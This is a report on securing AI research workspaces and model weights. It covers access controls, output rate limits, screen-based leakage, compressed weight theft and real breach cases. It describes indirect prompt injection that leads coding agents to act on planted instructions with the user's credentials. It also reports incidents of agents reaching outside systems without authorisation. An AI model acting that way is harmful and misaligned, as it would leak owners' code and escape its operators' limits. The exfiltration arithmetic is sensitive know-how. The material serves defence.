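The logs should cover logins, new credentials, repository downloads, training jobs, blocked connections and released files. The workspace should send them to another system immediately, because an attacker who controls the workspace can delete anything stored there. From SL2 up, RAND calls for keeping records of sensitive interactions in a system that allows new entries but no edits. Sensitive interactions include direct access to the weights and changes to code that can read them.

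RAND's SL3 adds automatic detection of unusual activity and manual checks of a sample of sensitive interactions. If a researcher who normally downloads three repositories suddenly requests 60, the system should raise an alert within minutes. Logs can contain fragments of code and accidentally recorded passwords, so the company should restrict who can read the logs.

### The administration layer

Hypervisor administrators can copy the disk and memory of every workspace. Administrators of the identity system, which controls who may log in to what, can give themselves anyone's access. An attacker who takes over either kind of account doesn't have to break into workspaces one at a time. Laptops have a similar weakness, since the software that manages them can usually install programs on all of them. But remote workspaces also put all the code on machines that a few people control.

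The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends treating the management systems of AI data centres as "Tier-0", the most sensitive category, and isolating their networks. It specifically mentions baseboard management controllers, small computers built into servers that let administrators control them remotely even when the operating system isn't running. A researcher's workspace should have no network route to any of these management systems.

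Administrators need separate accounts for this work and dedicated devices that they don't use for email or browsing. The company should also divide the work, so the person who runs the hypervisor can't change the identity system or erase the logs. It should require at least two people to approve each change, which is called multi-party authorization.

Anthropic uses a version of this for access to model weights. An employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason for the request and gets a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. This makes one stolen account less likely to expose the weights. However, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't claim to stop what it calls sophisticated insiders, a group that includes anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process weights. A colleague may approve a plausible request without much thought, and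 malware can act after the request is approved.

The approval step also has to be impossible to bypass. RAND warns about features that force a change through and about people editing files directly instead of using the standard tools. OpenAI described keeping its infrastructure settings as code, with several people approving each change before it took effect. An automated system also checked, usually several times a day, that the real settings matched the approved ones. Such a system can change everything it manages, so it belongs in the administration layer too. OpenAI restricted who could create or start the system's jobs.

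### Training a model without being able to read it

RAND says that at SL3, even authorised users should have no direct read access to the weights. Researchers must still be able to train and debug the model, so a company can begin by running training jobs under a separate account from the researcher's. The researcher can submit a job and see its results, but only the job's account can open the weights. Checkpoints go to storage that the workspace can't read.

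This separation fails if researchers can put any code in the job. The job has to read the weights, so its code could copy them into a log file or an output folder that researchers can open from the workspace. The company has to control what the job's code does or what comes out of it. RAND offers three alternatives, one of which lets users run any code but strictly limits the rate of output.

With a reviewed interface, researchers use the weights only through functions that the security team has certified as difficult to abuse. The simplest function accepts text and returns the model's answer. For fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), RAND suggests a pair of functions. The first takes the numerical form of an input and returns the results from the model's final layer. The researcher's own code works out how those results should change and passes that information, as gradients,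 to the second function, which works backwards through the model and returns gradients for the input. The update to the weights would presumably happen on the protected side.

Certifying a function is harder than checking that it doesn't copy the weights. RAND gives the example of code that reads one weight at a time, which a user can run repeatedly until they have them all. It also warns against letting researchers supply an arbitrary loss function, the formula that measures how wrong a model is, because a formula that can refer to the weights can reveal them in its result. Even a narrow interface may leak something, and RAND cites a 2024 paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

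Much training code can stay outside the interface. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program scores the model's answers, and the model learns to produce higher-scoring ones. That program needs the answers but not the weights, so a researcher can change it every hour without a security review. A change to the model's architecture does need a review, because it affects code that handles the weights directly. RAND calls for at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code and accepts that security reviews may cause significant delays. Training jobs should return measurements in a fixed format, because a free-form log could contain anything.

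RAND's other option is an isolated computer or network with no outside connections, where engineers can run any code on the weights with unlimited output. The company disables USB and Bluetooth and prevents people from carrying storage or other electronics in or out. The approach relies on people being unable to take much away in their memory or on paper. RAND calls it promising for the most flexible work but says it costs more and is harder to scale. RAND also warns that making sure nobody is carrying a digital device may become harder.

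RAND would let up to 50 people use an isolated network with direct access to the weights and up to 20 people copy them. Each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. Some experts RAND interviewed said that weights can't be secure unless access is limited to the low tens of people, while others considered that limit unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that better interfaces would make it easier to limit access, which seems right, since a researcher who can do the work through an interface doesn't need direct access.

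Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is the hardest case. RAND warns that much of the popular debugging and interpretability software needs full access to the weights, so it meets none of RAND's three alternatives. A company that adopts the rule without preparing for this will either stop the research or soon start granting exceptions.

Some of the work can move to other models. RAND's research benchmark focuses on trained large-scale models, so a lab can give researchers direct access to small experimental models. Copies of a model that is already public don't need to be hidden either. For the protected model, the security team can add common measurements to the reviewed interface, such as the average size of the gradients in each layer. The remaining work has to happen on the isolated network, where the existing software can run unchanged.

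Hardware may eventually make this easier. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while a protected part of the processor works on it, so even a server administrator shouldn't be able to read it. RAND's experts strongly supported it in 2024 but considered it unready for production. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field most needed. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. The *Open Questions* list in the draft SL5 standard still includes whether hardware can verify that a machine performs only approved operations during training, fine-tuning and interpretability work. Confidential computing wouldn't stop a researcher's own approved code from leaking the weights.

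### Coding agents

AI coding agents write programs, run them and fix the errors. According to NVIDIA, they run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. An agent started in a researcher's workspace can therefore typically read the researcher's SSH keys, cloud logins and access tokens, even those unrelated to its task.

NVIDIA considers indirect prompt injection the main threat. An attacker places instructions in something the agent will read, such as a public repository or a project's instruction file, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. The agent is already in the workspace and can act with the user's credentials, so the attacker doesn't need to break in.

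Many products ask the user to approve each risky action, but NVIDIA points out that people get used to these prompts and start approving them without reading. Controls inside the agent's own software can inspect a command before it starts, but they can't detect what other programs the command launches once it is running. For example, an agent that is only allowed to run an approved testing tool could write a test that opens a network connection.

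A firewall outside the workspace blocks an unapproved connection no matter which program started it, or whether the agent made a mistake or is following an attacker's instructions. NVIDIA suggests letting users approve unfamiliar connections case by case, with a company blocklist they can't override. For workspaces that hold private training code, the company should leave these decisions to the people who maintain the approved list, because otherwise a tired researcher can undo the most important protection with one click.

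In 2026 AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had accessed outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes the company made after one such incident. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any workload that runs model-written code. It also designed its network controls so that compromising a single workload or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. Many corporate networks would not meet that standard, because they trust shared internal services more than the machines that use them.

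An agent should run in its own virtual machine under its own identity, starting with no credentials. The broker can then issue a short-lived token for the repository the agent is working on. Ideally, a separate program adds the token to approved requests so that the agent never sees it. The agent also shouldn't be able to change its configuration files, even with the user's approval. NVIDIA notes that a malicious configuration saved to a shared repository can affect everyone who clones it.

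The agent sends parts of the code to its language model. If another company runs that model, private code leaves the workspace through a connection that the firewall has to allow. An AI developer can avoid this by using a model on its own servers.

There are still no standard rules for AI agents. The people Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for them third in importance, behind a national deterrence strategy and better sharing of incident information.

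### An example with 200 people

A hypothetical lab with 200 staff, 150 of whom write code, sets up three classes of workspace according to what each can read. A person may use more than one class, but each account works in only one.

| | Open | Research | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 150 | 110 | 12 |
| Contents | Public code and models | Private code for assigned projects, small experimental models | Full weights of the main model |
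| Connections | Internet through a filtering proxy | Package mirror, job scheduler, reviewed weight interface | None outside a guarded room |
| Files out | Allowed | After review | None |
| Coding agents | Allowed | Allowed in separate virtual machines | Only with a model that runs inside the room |
| Rebuild | Weekly | Weekly | After each project |

A researcher in the second class wants to fine-tune the main model. She opens her workspace and receives a token for the two repositories her project uses. She installs a package from the mirror and submits the job, which runs under an account she can't use herself. Partway through the run, the training error jumps.

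She uses the reviewed interface to get the average gradient size in each layer and sees that one layer's is very different from the others. She then reproduces the problem on a small model she can open freely, and finds a mistake in the code that prepares the data. If the small model had behaved normally, she would have asked one of the 12 people with access to the guarded room to investigate. Security staff carry code into the room on storage that never leaves it, and people take only written notes out.

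A researcher asks a coding agent to fix a mistake in her code. The agent gets its own virtual machine and a token that gives it access to one repository. If a document it reads contains hidden instructions to send the code elsewhere, the firewall blocks the connection and alerts the security team. The agent could still write a bad change into the repository, so another researcher reviews its work before anyone runs it on the cluster.

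If each of the 110 researchers releases two files a week and each review takes five minutes, reviewers spend about 18 hours a week checking files. If automatic checks can safely pass three-quarters of the files, such as small graphs, this falls to less than five hours.

The lab has to set its own limits on access to weights. RAND's cap of 50 people on an isolated network is too loose here because it would allow access to a quarter of the lab. The lab limits access to 12 people and lets only four of them make copies, each with the required approvals.

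Staffing the security team is harder. At SL3, RAND calls for at least two dozen people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger. For this lab, that means 24 people, or 12% of its staff. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that 5.2% of its staff worked in security and related roles. A smaller team could rent workspaces from a cloud provider, which would run the hypervisor, but the lab would then also have to trust the provider's administrators. The weights would need separate hardware in any case, because RAND's SL3 rules prohibit sharing machines that store them with other organisations.

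## How much code or model data can leave through the screen

Suppose a company uses pixel streaming, turns off the clipboard, printing and drive redirection, and blocks outbound connections from the workspace. The server still has to send the laptop a picture of the screen, and anyone who can save that picture can take away whatever it shows. How long a theft takes depends on how much data the thief wants and how fast it can leave:

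time = size ÷ rate

Three example assets differ greatly in size. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A company's code base might be 40 megabytes, or about a million lines. A written explanation of an algorithmic insight might be 2 kilobytes, or about one screenful.

The table compares two rates. The first, 10 megabits per second, is a plausible bandwidth for a busy display stream. It is also the theoretical maximum rate at which a thief could take data through that stream, since the laptop can't receive more information than the compressed stream contains. The second, much lower rate, 400 kilobytes an hour, is RAND's example of an output limit for a server that holds weights.

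| Asset | Size | At 10 megabits per second | At 400 kilobytes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 500 GB | 4.6 days | 143 years |
| Code base | 40 MB | 32 seconds | 100 hours |
| Algorithmic insight | 2 KB | Under a second | 18 seconds |

A rate cap protects the weights very well, but it delays the theft of the code base by about four days. That delay helps only if somebody notices the theft in that time. To make the theft last a year, the company would have to cap output at about 110 lines an hour, and a programmer often needs to read more than that.

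A cap on outgoing data does not usefully protect the insight, because stretching its theft to a year would mean letting out only about one short word a day. For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that fewer people see any one insight and very few know the whole method.

### Why screen-only access is not a cap

Code can leave through the screen much faster than a person can read it. A program in the session can page through files while another program on the laptop saves an image of every screen. At 50 lines a screen, the code base fills 20,000 screens, which takes under six hours to capture at one screen a second. Text-recognition software can then turn the images back into text.

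If that software gets 99.9% of characters right, the stolen copy contains about 40,000 errors. Much of it wouldn't run without repairs, but a competent engineer could still read it and learn how the company trains its models.

Weights would take much longer to steal this way. Shown as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters per byte, 500 gigabytes would fill 500 million screens and take almost 16 years at one screen a second. The company shouldn't rely on that figure, because an image can hold far more data than readable text. An uncompressed full-HD picture that changes 30 times a second carries about 1.5 gigabits per second, enough to copy the weights in about 45 minutes.

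Compression and the network connection reduce this to about 10 megabits per second. But administrators usually choose compression and bandwidth settings for picture quality, and may allow more bandwidth for video or 3D work. At 50 megabits per second, the minimum time to send the weights out through the screen falls from 4.6 days to 22 hours.

In practice a thief gets less than the full bandwidth. Lossy video codecs destroy any data that depends on the fine detail they discard. The frame rate limits how many different images arrive each second, and a server may send fewer when the connection is busy. Malware on the laptop may be able to copy the exact pixels, but a phone camera can lose data to glare, poor focus and images that change during an exposure. A thief also needs error correction, which is extra data for repairing mistakes. If it makes up a third of the transmission, the usable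 rate falls by a third.

These obstacles slow a thief down, but they are a poor basis for a security claim because a better camera or a sharper display setting weakens them. Even if together they removed 90% of the 10 megabits, copying the weights would take 46 days and copying the code base would take a little over five minutes.

The company has to apply the limit of 400 kilobytes an hour to the connection between the server that holds the weights and the workspace, rather than to the display stream. If the display stream were limited to that rate, a single compressed screenshot of 200 kilobytes would take half an hour to arrive. Limiting the connection to the server keeps the researcher's desktop responsive, while neither the researcher nor malware in the session can pull data about the weights into that desktop faster than the limit allows.

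### Leaks from screens and lights to cameras

A camera pointed at the screen bypasses every control on the laptop and the network. Most published research on such leaks is about a harder attack than taking a photograph, in which malware on a computer with no network connection sends signals to a nearby camera without the user noticing.

*VisiSploit* (2016) describes a way to hide an image on an ordinary LCD screen, even while the user is working. The user can't see the image, but a nearby digital camera can record it and software can reconstruct it. In the attack described in *BRIGHTNESS* (2020), malware slightly changes the screen's brightness and a security camera records the changes. That camera may already be in the room for good reasons, so a company worried about such attacks should check where its cameras point and who can view the recordings.

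*xLED* (2017) reports measured rates of data leakage through indicator lights, which are much simpler than screens. Infrared lights that an attacker installed on a storage device leaked 15 bits per second, and keyboard lights leaked 150 bits per second each. The paper's own experiments on network routers and switches reached more than 1,000 bits per second per light.

At 1,000 bits per second, sending the insight takes 16 seconds, the code base 3.7 days and the weights 127 years. Even the 15-bit-per-second channel could send the insight in 18 minutes. These rates are a poor guide to how fast a screen could pass data to a camera, because an indicator light is a single point and a full-HD screen has about two million pixels. Hiding the signal from the user also slows transmission, and a dishonest employee working alone doesn't need to hide it.

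That employee doesn't need malware either, because one photograph of the screen captures the insight. Photographing all 20,000 screens of the code base by hand, at five seconds each, would take about 28 hours, but filming the most important files while scrolling through them would take minutes. A company can ban phones from a guarded room but has no practical way to enforce that ban in an employee's home.

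### RAND's limit on output

RAND proposes a rate-limited server as one of its SL3 alternatives to letting people read the weights directly. Authorised users upload code and data through one connection, which sends nothing back, and receive their results through another at a limited rate. Because of that limit, the security team doesn't have to work out whether each program could leak the weights. RAND suggests keeping all users' combined yearly output below 1% of the size of the weights.

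RAND's example of 400 kilobytes an hour meets that rule. A server sending at this rate all year would release 3.5 gigabytes, or 0.7% of the 500-gigabyte model. RAND gives the rate as about 100 bits per second, apparently by mistake, since it is about 111 *bytes* per second, or 890 bits. An administrator who set the limit to 100 bits per second would make it almost nine times stricter than intended.

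Whether researchers can work within the limit depends on what they need to see. If a model has 100 layers and a researcher wants one 4-byte measurement from each, the result is 400 bytes, and the server can return a thousand such results an hour. A single layer's internal values for one token, however, might be 10,000 numbers of 2 bytes each, and the server could return only 20 such sets an hour. A researcher studying those values would have to analyse most of the data on the server and bring back only a summary.

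RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have 1 gigabyte of output a month to use as they wish. It says companies may need to develop software that sends results efficiently and prevents people from accidentally using up their quota. There should also be a hard limit on the number of accounts with a quota, such as 50 in RAND's example. A connection limited to 400 kilobytes an hour delivers only about 290 megabytes a month, so offering the full quota requires a faster connection.

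The combined quotas far exceed the 1% rule. Fifty accounts with 1 gigabyte a month each can take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 120% of the 500-gigabyte model and 60% of a 1-terabyte model, the size RAND mentions when it proposes the quota. A single account's 12 gigabytes a year exceeds 1% of either model. RAND's access rules for SL3 allow up to 100 people this kind of access, which would double the total. To stay within 1% of the 500-gigabyte model over a year, each of the 50 accounts could have only about 8 megabytes a month.

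The quota still achieves much of what RAND intends. One dishonest researcher would need almost 42 years to take the whole model, and ten working together would need about four. But an attacker who could use all 50 accounts would need only ten months, and one who took over the system that counts the quotas might not have to wait. A company should therefore enforce the total limit separately, on equipment that neither the researchers nor the server's software can reconfigure, and divide that total among the researchers.

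The total also needs a safety margin. RAND advises companies to assume 4-bit weights even if they store the model at higher precision, because a thief can discard the extra bits and still have a good model. A thief may not need all of the parameters, either. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, and RAND says a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. It recommends planning for an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one. For the 500-gigabyte model, the 1% rule would then apply to 50 gigabytes, which allows 57 kilobytes an hour instead of 400.

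RAND doubts that 1% of a model's weights would be of much use. It also warns that rate limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. A model with 10 billion parameters at 4 bits each is 5 gigabytes, so one person could take it out in five months under the 1-gigabyte monthly quota.

The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about rate limits. Some considered them an extremely useful way to prevent theft with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. The arithmetic supports the optimists when a dedicated server holds a very large model and returns short results. The critics have a stronger case when research needs a lot of raw data from inside the model, or when rate limits are used to protect code.

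### How compression changes the sums

A thief can also compress the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) tests how far this can go. Companies normally compress models in ways that keep them fast to run, but a thief can accept a copy that doesn't work properly at first and repair it later with more training.

The researchers divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a list of typical groups. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way. To restore the model, they rebuilt approximate weights from the list and trained the result further.

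Researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small public model, to 1.15 bits per parameter. After further training to repair the damage, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. The repair used one billion tokens, about 0.01% of the developer's original training data. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same training, roughly the same as guessing, so the repair training alone didn't produce the ability.

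Qwen2-7B, a larger model, did much worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter. The researchers gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much as the smaller model got, so a thief with more computing power might recover more of its ability. They also report that Llama-3-70B might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter, because its compressed weights stayed very close to the originals. But they didn't run full evaluations of that model, and it may not work well even if the errors in its weights are small.

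Brown and colleagues describe their main result as sixteenfold compression, measured from weights stored at 16 bits each. A company that follows RAND's advice and assumes 4-bit weights has already accounted for most of that, but further compression from 4 bits to 1.15 still makes theft about 3.5 times faster. The table shows the effect of each compression level on a model with one trillion parameters.

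| Bits per parameter | Size | At 10 megabits per second | At 400 kilobytes per hour | With fifty 1-gigabyte monthly quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 19 days | 570 years | 3.3 years |
| 4 | 500 GB | 4.6 days | 143 years | 10 months |
| 1.15 (tested on a small model) | 144 GB | 32 hours | 41 years | 3 months |
| 0.1 (no full evaluation) | 12.5 GB | 2.8 hours | 3.6 years | About a week |

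RAND applies a tenfold margin, treating the 500-gigabyte model as if it were 50 gigabytes. That margin is enough for the 144-gigabyte copy but not for the 12.5-gigabyte one. If the 0.1-bit result holds up, the 1% rule would allow only about 14 kilobytes an hour.

A longer theft also gives the company more time to notice it. If the chance of detection on any day is *p* and the theft takes *T* days, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. Brown and colleagues assume a *p* of 0.1%. At 400 kilobytes an hour, a thief sending the 144-gigabyte copy would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finishing undetected, while one sending the 12.5-gigabyte copy would have a 27% chance. Either thief would almost certainly finish undetected through an uncapped display stream.

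The researchers used this formula for a different attack, in which a thief who has taken over a server that answers customers' questions hides pieces of the weights in the answers. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, up to 200,000 fake customer accounts and ten pages of text per account per day, with hidden data making up a tenth of the output. Stealing the uncompressed weights would take about 16 years and have a 0.25% chance of success. Compressing the weights to one thirty-second of their size would shorten the theft to about six months and raise the chance to 83%. If the service also sends customers images, the time would fall to less than four days.

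The daily detection rate is a guess, and the formula treats it as fixed, although a thief who sends more data is probably easier to spot. The researchers acknowledge this and add that compressing the weights uses computing power on the victim's server, which could expose the thief.

The researchers tried two ways to make the weights themselves harder to steal. Extra training to make a model less compressible raised the cost of compression by only 3–10%. Regularly rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour was meant to stop a thief from combining pieces taken at different times, but the researchers found a way to undo it. They call upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences. They also suggest limiting transfers between the company's own servers, so that a machine producing high-bandwidth video for customers doesn't have an equally fast connection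 to the weights.

### Bandwidth limits in practice

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on data leaving the environments where the company keeps its model weights. It calls them preliminary and more experimental than the company's other new controls, many of which follow established practice elsewhere. If the system detects unusual bandwidth use, security staff or software can block the traffic.

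Anthropic gives no rate in its description of its bandwidth controls, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Its goal is to set very low limits, which it expects will over time make it very difficult to remove the weights before someone detects the attempt, even if the attacker has already compromised much of the company's network. Anthropic also says it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and it sees the bandwidth controls as preparation for that.

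These measures were part of a security standard that does not cover state attackers who specifically target the company. The draft SL5 standard does cover them, and its physical bandwidth cap is meant to hold even if other security measures fail. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, staff would have to carry any transfer too large for the cap out of a weight enclave on encrypted storage devices.

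This could be expensive for a company that trains one model across several data centres, because the sites have to exchange large updates throughout the training run. Thiergart and colleagues say their limit may make such training infeasible. They mention a speculative alternative, reinforcement learning in which staff carry the updates between sites once a day. They list the security of long-distance connections between enclaves as an open question, so the requirement may change.

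### Capture blocking, watermarks and session recording

A rate cap does little to protect code and insights, so companies often use controls on the screen itself. Some prevent certain kinds of copying, while others only help identify who copied the material.

Capture blocking prevents some copying. The remote desktop software has the laptop's operating system exclude its window from screenshots and screen sharing, so a user who tries either gets a blank rectangle. This works well against accidents, such as sharing the wrong window in a video call, and against employees who would break a rule only if it were easy. It doesn't stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone. Malware with enough control over the laptop may also get around it, since the laptop has to decode the picture to display it.

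A company that relies on capture blocking should have the gateway refuse any client that doesn't support it. Otherwise a user can bypass the block by opening the same workspace in a browser or other software that doesn't enforce it.

A visible watermark puts the user's name and the time across the screen. It may discourage an employee who expects a photograph of the screen to be traced, but it doesn't stop anyone from taking one. An invisible watermark makes small changes to the picture that the company can look for in a leaked copy. Both kinds disappear if the thief extracts the text with text-recognition software or retypes it, which takes a minute or two for an insight of a few sentences.

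A watermark identifies the account whose session produced the picture. If malware took the screenshot, the account's owner is a victim, so investigators should check the laptop for malware before they accuse anyone.

Watermarks in model weights have similar limits. Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit message in one layer of a model to record when and where that copy had been stored. They recovered the whole message after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens, far fewer than the billion they used to repair a compressed model. They didn't test whether a thief could remove the watermark deliberately. The company also has to obtain the stolen weights to read the watermark, which is unlikely if a foreign government runs the model in secret.

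With session recording, the server saves what each user saw. Investigators can use the recording to find out which files a thief displayed and for how long, so the company knows what it has lost. Recording prevents a theft only if a person or program acts on it while the session is still open. For example, software could end a session that pages through hundreds of files at a steady speed no human reader would keep up. That check wouldn't catch someone who reads one important page at a normal pace.

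Full recordings also take up a lot of storage. At 10 megabits per second, an eight-hour day produces 36 gigabytes, so the 110 researchers in the earlier example would generate about 4 terabytes a day. Real sessions use less because the screen is often still, and the company can choose to save only sessions that involve its most sensitive projects. The recordings also contain the code and insights that the company wants to protect, all in one place and in readable form. They need at least as much protection as the workspaces, and the company should delete them as soon as investigators no longer need them.

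## What an attacker on a compromised laptop can do

Malware on a researcher's laptop can record what she types, copy what she sees, and send another computer the token that proves she has logged in. It can also use the session she has opened. Moving the files to a server doesn't prevent any of this, because her keystrokes, the image of her code and the token still pass through the laptop, but it can limit what an attacker gains.

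### An experiment with virtual desktops on phones

At the 2014 Black Hat security conference, Brodie and Shaulov of the phone-security company Lacoon showed that a virtual desktop does little to protect a device that an attacker already controls. In *Practical Attacks against Virtual Desktop Infrastructure (VDI) Solutions*, they used Android and Apple mobile devices and didn't look for flaws in the virtual desktop products themselves.

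They began with mSpy, a commercial monitoring app that cost less than $50. On an Android device, it recorded the password as the user typed it into the virtual desktop client. On an Apple device, they had the victim accept a malicious configuration profile, which made the device trust their certificates and send its traffic through their server. They could then decrypt the connection and recover the password, which the Citrix client had only lightly scrambled.

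The other two demonstrations required full control of an Android device, which the researchers gained through a known flaw. They attached a debugging tool to the Citrix client and read the login details from the running program. They also recorded the screen whenever a virtual desktop client was open. When the user opened a document, their software sent the client the keystrokes for "select all" and "copy", then took the text from the clipboard. The user would have seen only a brief flicker.

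Brodie and Shaulov concluded that virtual desktops reduce the loss from a stolen device but depend on the integrity of the device that displays them. Their company sold phone protection, so it stood to gain from that conclusion. They gave no success rates, and phones have changed a lot since 2014. But the attacks worked because the client had to handle the password and the screen image in usable form, and it still does. Laptops also tend to isolate programs from each other less strictly than phones do. On Windows, an ordinary program can usually record the same user's keystrokes and screen without administrator rights, while macOS first asks the user for permission.

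### Reading keystrokes

A keylogger captures everything the user types, including passwords. If a researcher types a 2-kilobyte note about a new training technique, the attacker has the whole idea after about 2,000 key presses, however well the server protects the note.

A keylogger helped attackers steal customer backups from LastPass, which makes a password manager. *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, fined the company about £1.2 million and describes two break-ins in August 2022. The regulator had no proof that the same attacker carried out both.

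In the earlier break-in, an attacker compromised a software developer's company MacBook and copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories. The stolen code included an encrypted copy of the key that protected the customer backups. To use it, the attacker needed a decryption key and an access key for the company's Amazon cloud storage. Four senior engineers kept the decryption key in their LastPass work vaults.

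One of the four opened that vault on a home computer that also ran an outdated version of Plex, a program for streaming films. The attacker used a known flaw in Plex to install a keylogger. LastPass let staff into its internal network only from company laptops, but it let them open their work vaults over the internet from any device. A company that checks devices carefully at its gateway can make the same mistake with a password manager or any other online service that holds credentials.

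The keylogger captured the engineer's master password. TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineers home computer* quotes LastPass as saying this happened after the engineer had passed multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The attacker also had to get past MFA to log in from elsewhere, and the ICO found that they did so with a stolen "trusted device" cookie, which a login system uses to recognise a device it has already checked.

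LastPass replaced its storage access keys between 16 and 18 August, but the attacker exported the engineer's vault on 20 August and so presumably got the new keys. The attacker continued copying the backups until 22 September. The backups contained customers' encrypted password vaults and personal data, including the email addresses of 1.6 million UK customers.

LastPass had logging and alerts in place. ITBusiness.ca's *Senior LastPass developer's home computer hacked* quotes the company as saying that the attacker's use of valid credentials made the activity hard to distinguish from normal work. Amazon's monitoring service raised an alert on 15 October, three weeks after the copying had stopped. LastPass's security team didn't learn of the alert for another 18 days because of confusion about who should respond.

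A hardware security key makes a captured password much less useful. When a user registers the key with a service, the key creates a pair of linked numbers, keeps the private number and gives the service the public one. At each login the service sends a random challenge, the user touches the key, and the key signs the challenge with the private number. The signature also covers the website's address, so a signature made on a fake login page doesn't work on the real site. The private number never leaves the key, so a keylogger can't record it.

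A hardware key would not have stopped an attacker from using LastPass's trusted-device cookie if the login system had still accepted it in place of the second factor. Companies should therefore turn off "remember this device" for systems that hold code or credentials. A hardware key also doesn't hide what the user types after logging in.

### Reading the screen

Malware that reads the screen can capture the code, documents and chat messages shown there, including any passwords or recovery codes in them. It needs to record only while the remote client is open, as Brodie and Shaulov's malware did. If the user works in a remote IDE or browser-based editor, the malware can also read the full text of open files from the laptop's memory.

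The ICO cites a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that a compromised device could give an attacker "relatively easy access" to data as the browser displays it, along with saved credentials and session tokens.

Capture blocking is unreliable against malware that controls the laptop, so it is safer to put less on the screen. Passwords and access tokens never need to appear there if a credential broker passes them directly to the program that uses them. A researcher should also have to open the most sensitive documents in a separate session. Malware then can't read them while she does ordinary work, though it can still see anything she opens.

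### Stealing session tokens and keys

An attacker who copies a session token can work from any computer until the token expires or the company cancels it. A copied SSH key or cloud access key can be worse, because companies often leave such keys valid for months.

CircleCI (2023), whose service builds and tests other companies' software, reported losing customer data to such a theft. On 16 December 2022 an attacker infected an engineer's laptop with malware that the company's antivirus software didn't detect. The malware copied a cookie from the engineer's single sign-on session, which gives staff access to many services after one login. The engineer had already completed two-factor authentication for that session, so the attacker could use the cookie to impersonate them from another location.

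The engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, so the attacker could create them too. The attacker explored those systems on 19 December and took customers' keys, tokens and settings on 22 December. CircleCI had encrypted this data on disk, but the attacker extracted the encryption keys from a running program. The company began investigating on 29 December after a customer reported suspicious activity. It shut off the engineer's access on 4 January, 13 days after the theft.

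A similar theft in 2025 cost far more. *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (The Hacker News, 2025) quotes preliminary findings from Safe{Wallet}, which provides software that lets several people jointly approve cryptocurrency transfers. According to those findings, on 4 February attackers compromised the Mac of a developer with unusually broad access, who had downloaded a software project presented as a stock-investment simulator. They took over the developer's active Amazon cloud sessions and timed their activity to match the developer's working hours.

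Between 19 and 21 February, Safe's website contained malicious code that the attackers had added. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that used Safe, lost about $1.5 billion through what the Safe Ecosystem Foundation calls a "disguised malicious transaction". The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean operation that the agency calls TraderTraitor. Some details may never be known because the attackers deleted their malware and the laptop's command history, according to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*.

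Safe's Amazon sessions required MFA again every 12 hours, and the attackers tried and failed to register their own MFA device, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe's internal investigation reveals developer's laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. A token they copied on 4 February would have expired about two weeks before they changed the website, so they presumably kept taking new ones from the laptop.

Short sessions work better when the attacker has only one chance to copy a token, for example from a laptop that the company then cleans. An attacker who copies a 12-hour token at a random moment can use it for six hours on average, compared with seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute token. Even the shorter time is enough to copy 40 megabytes of code, which takes about three seconds at 100 megabits per second.

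Device-bound session credentials make a copied session token less useful to a thief. When the user logs in, the laptop's security chip creates a private key that can't leave the chip, and the server records the matching public key. The server then issues a token that lasts only a few minutes. To renew it, the laptop has to sign a new challenge with the private key. A thief can use a copied token on another computer until it expires but can't renew it. In stricter designs, the laptop signs every request, so a copied token doesn't work on another computer at all. Both versions require support from the service, so a company should check every service that holds code or credentials.

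Device binding would have disrupted all three attacks. CircleCI's attacker used the stolen session from a remote location, and LastPass's attacker opened the engineer's vault remotely. Safe's attackers connected through a commercial VPN from a system apparently running Kali Linux, which security testers use to probe networks. The attackers might instead have worked through the infected devices, but those devices would have had to be switched on and connected, and the attackers would have left more activity on them for security software to detect.

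Device attestation lets the gateway check a laptop's software before it accepts a session. As the laptop starts, it calculates a fingerprint of each component before running it and sends the fingerprint to the security chip. The chip combines each new fingerprint with the running result:

new value = hash(old value, new fingerprint)

A hash is a short code that changes unpredictably if any of its input changes. Software that loads later can't restore an earlier value, so it can't erase the record of what ran before it. The chip signs the final value, and the gateway compares it with the value for approved software.

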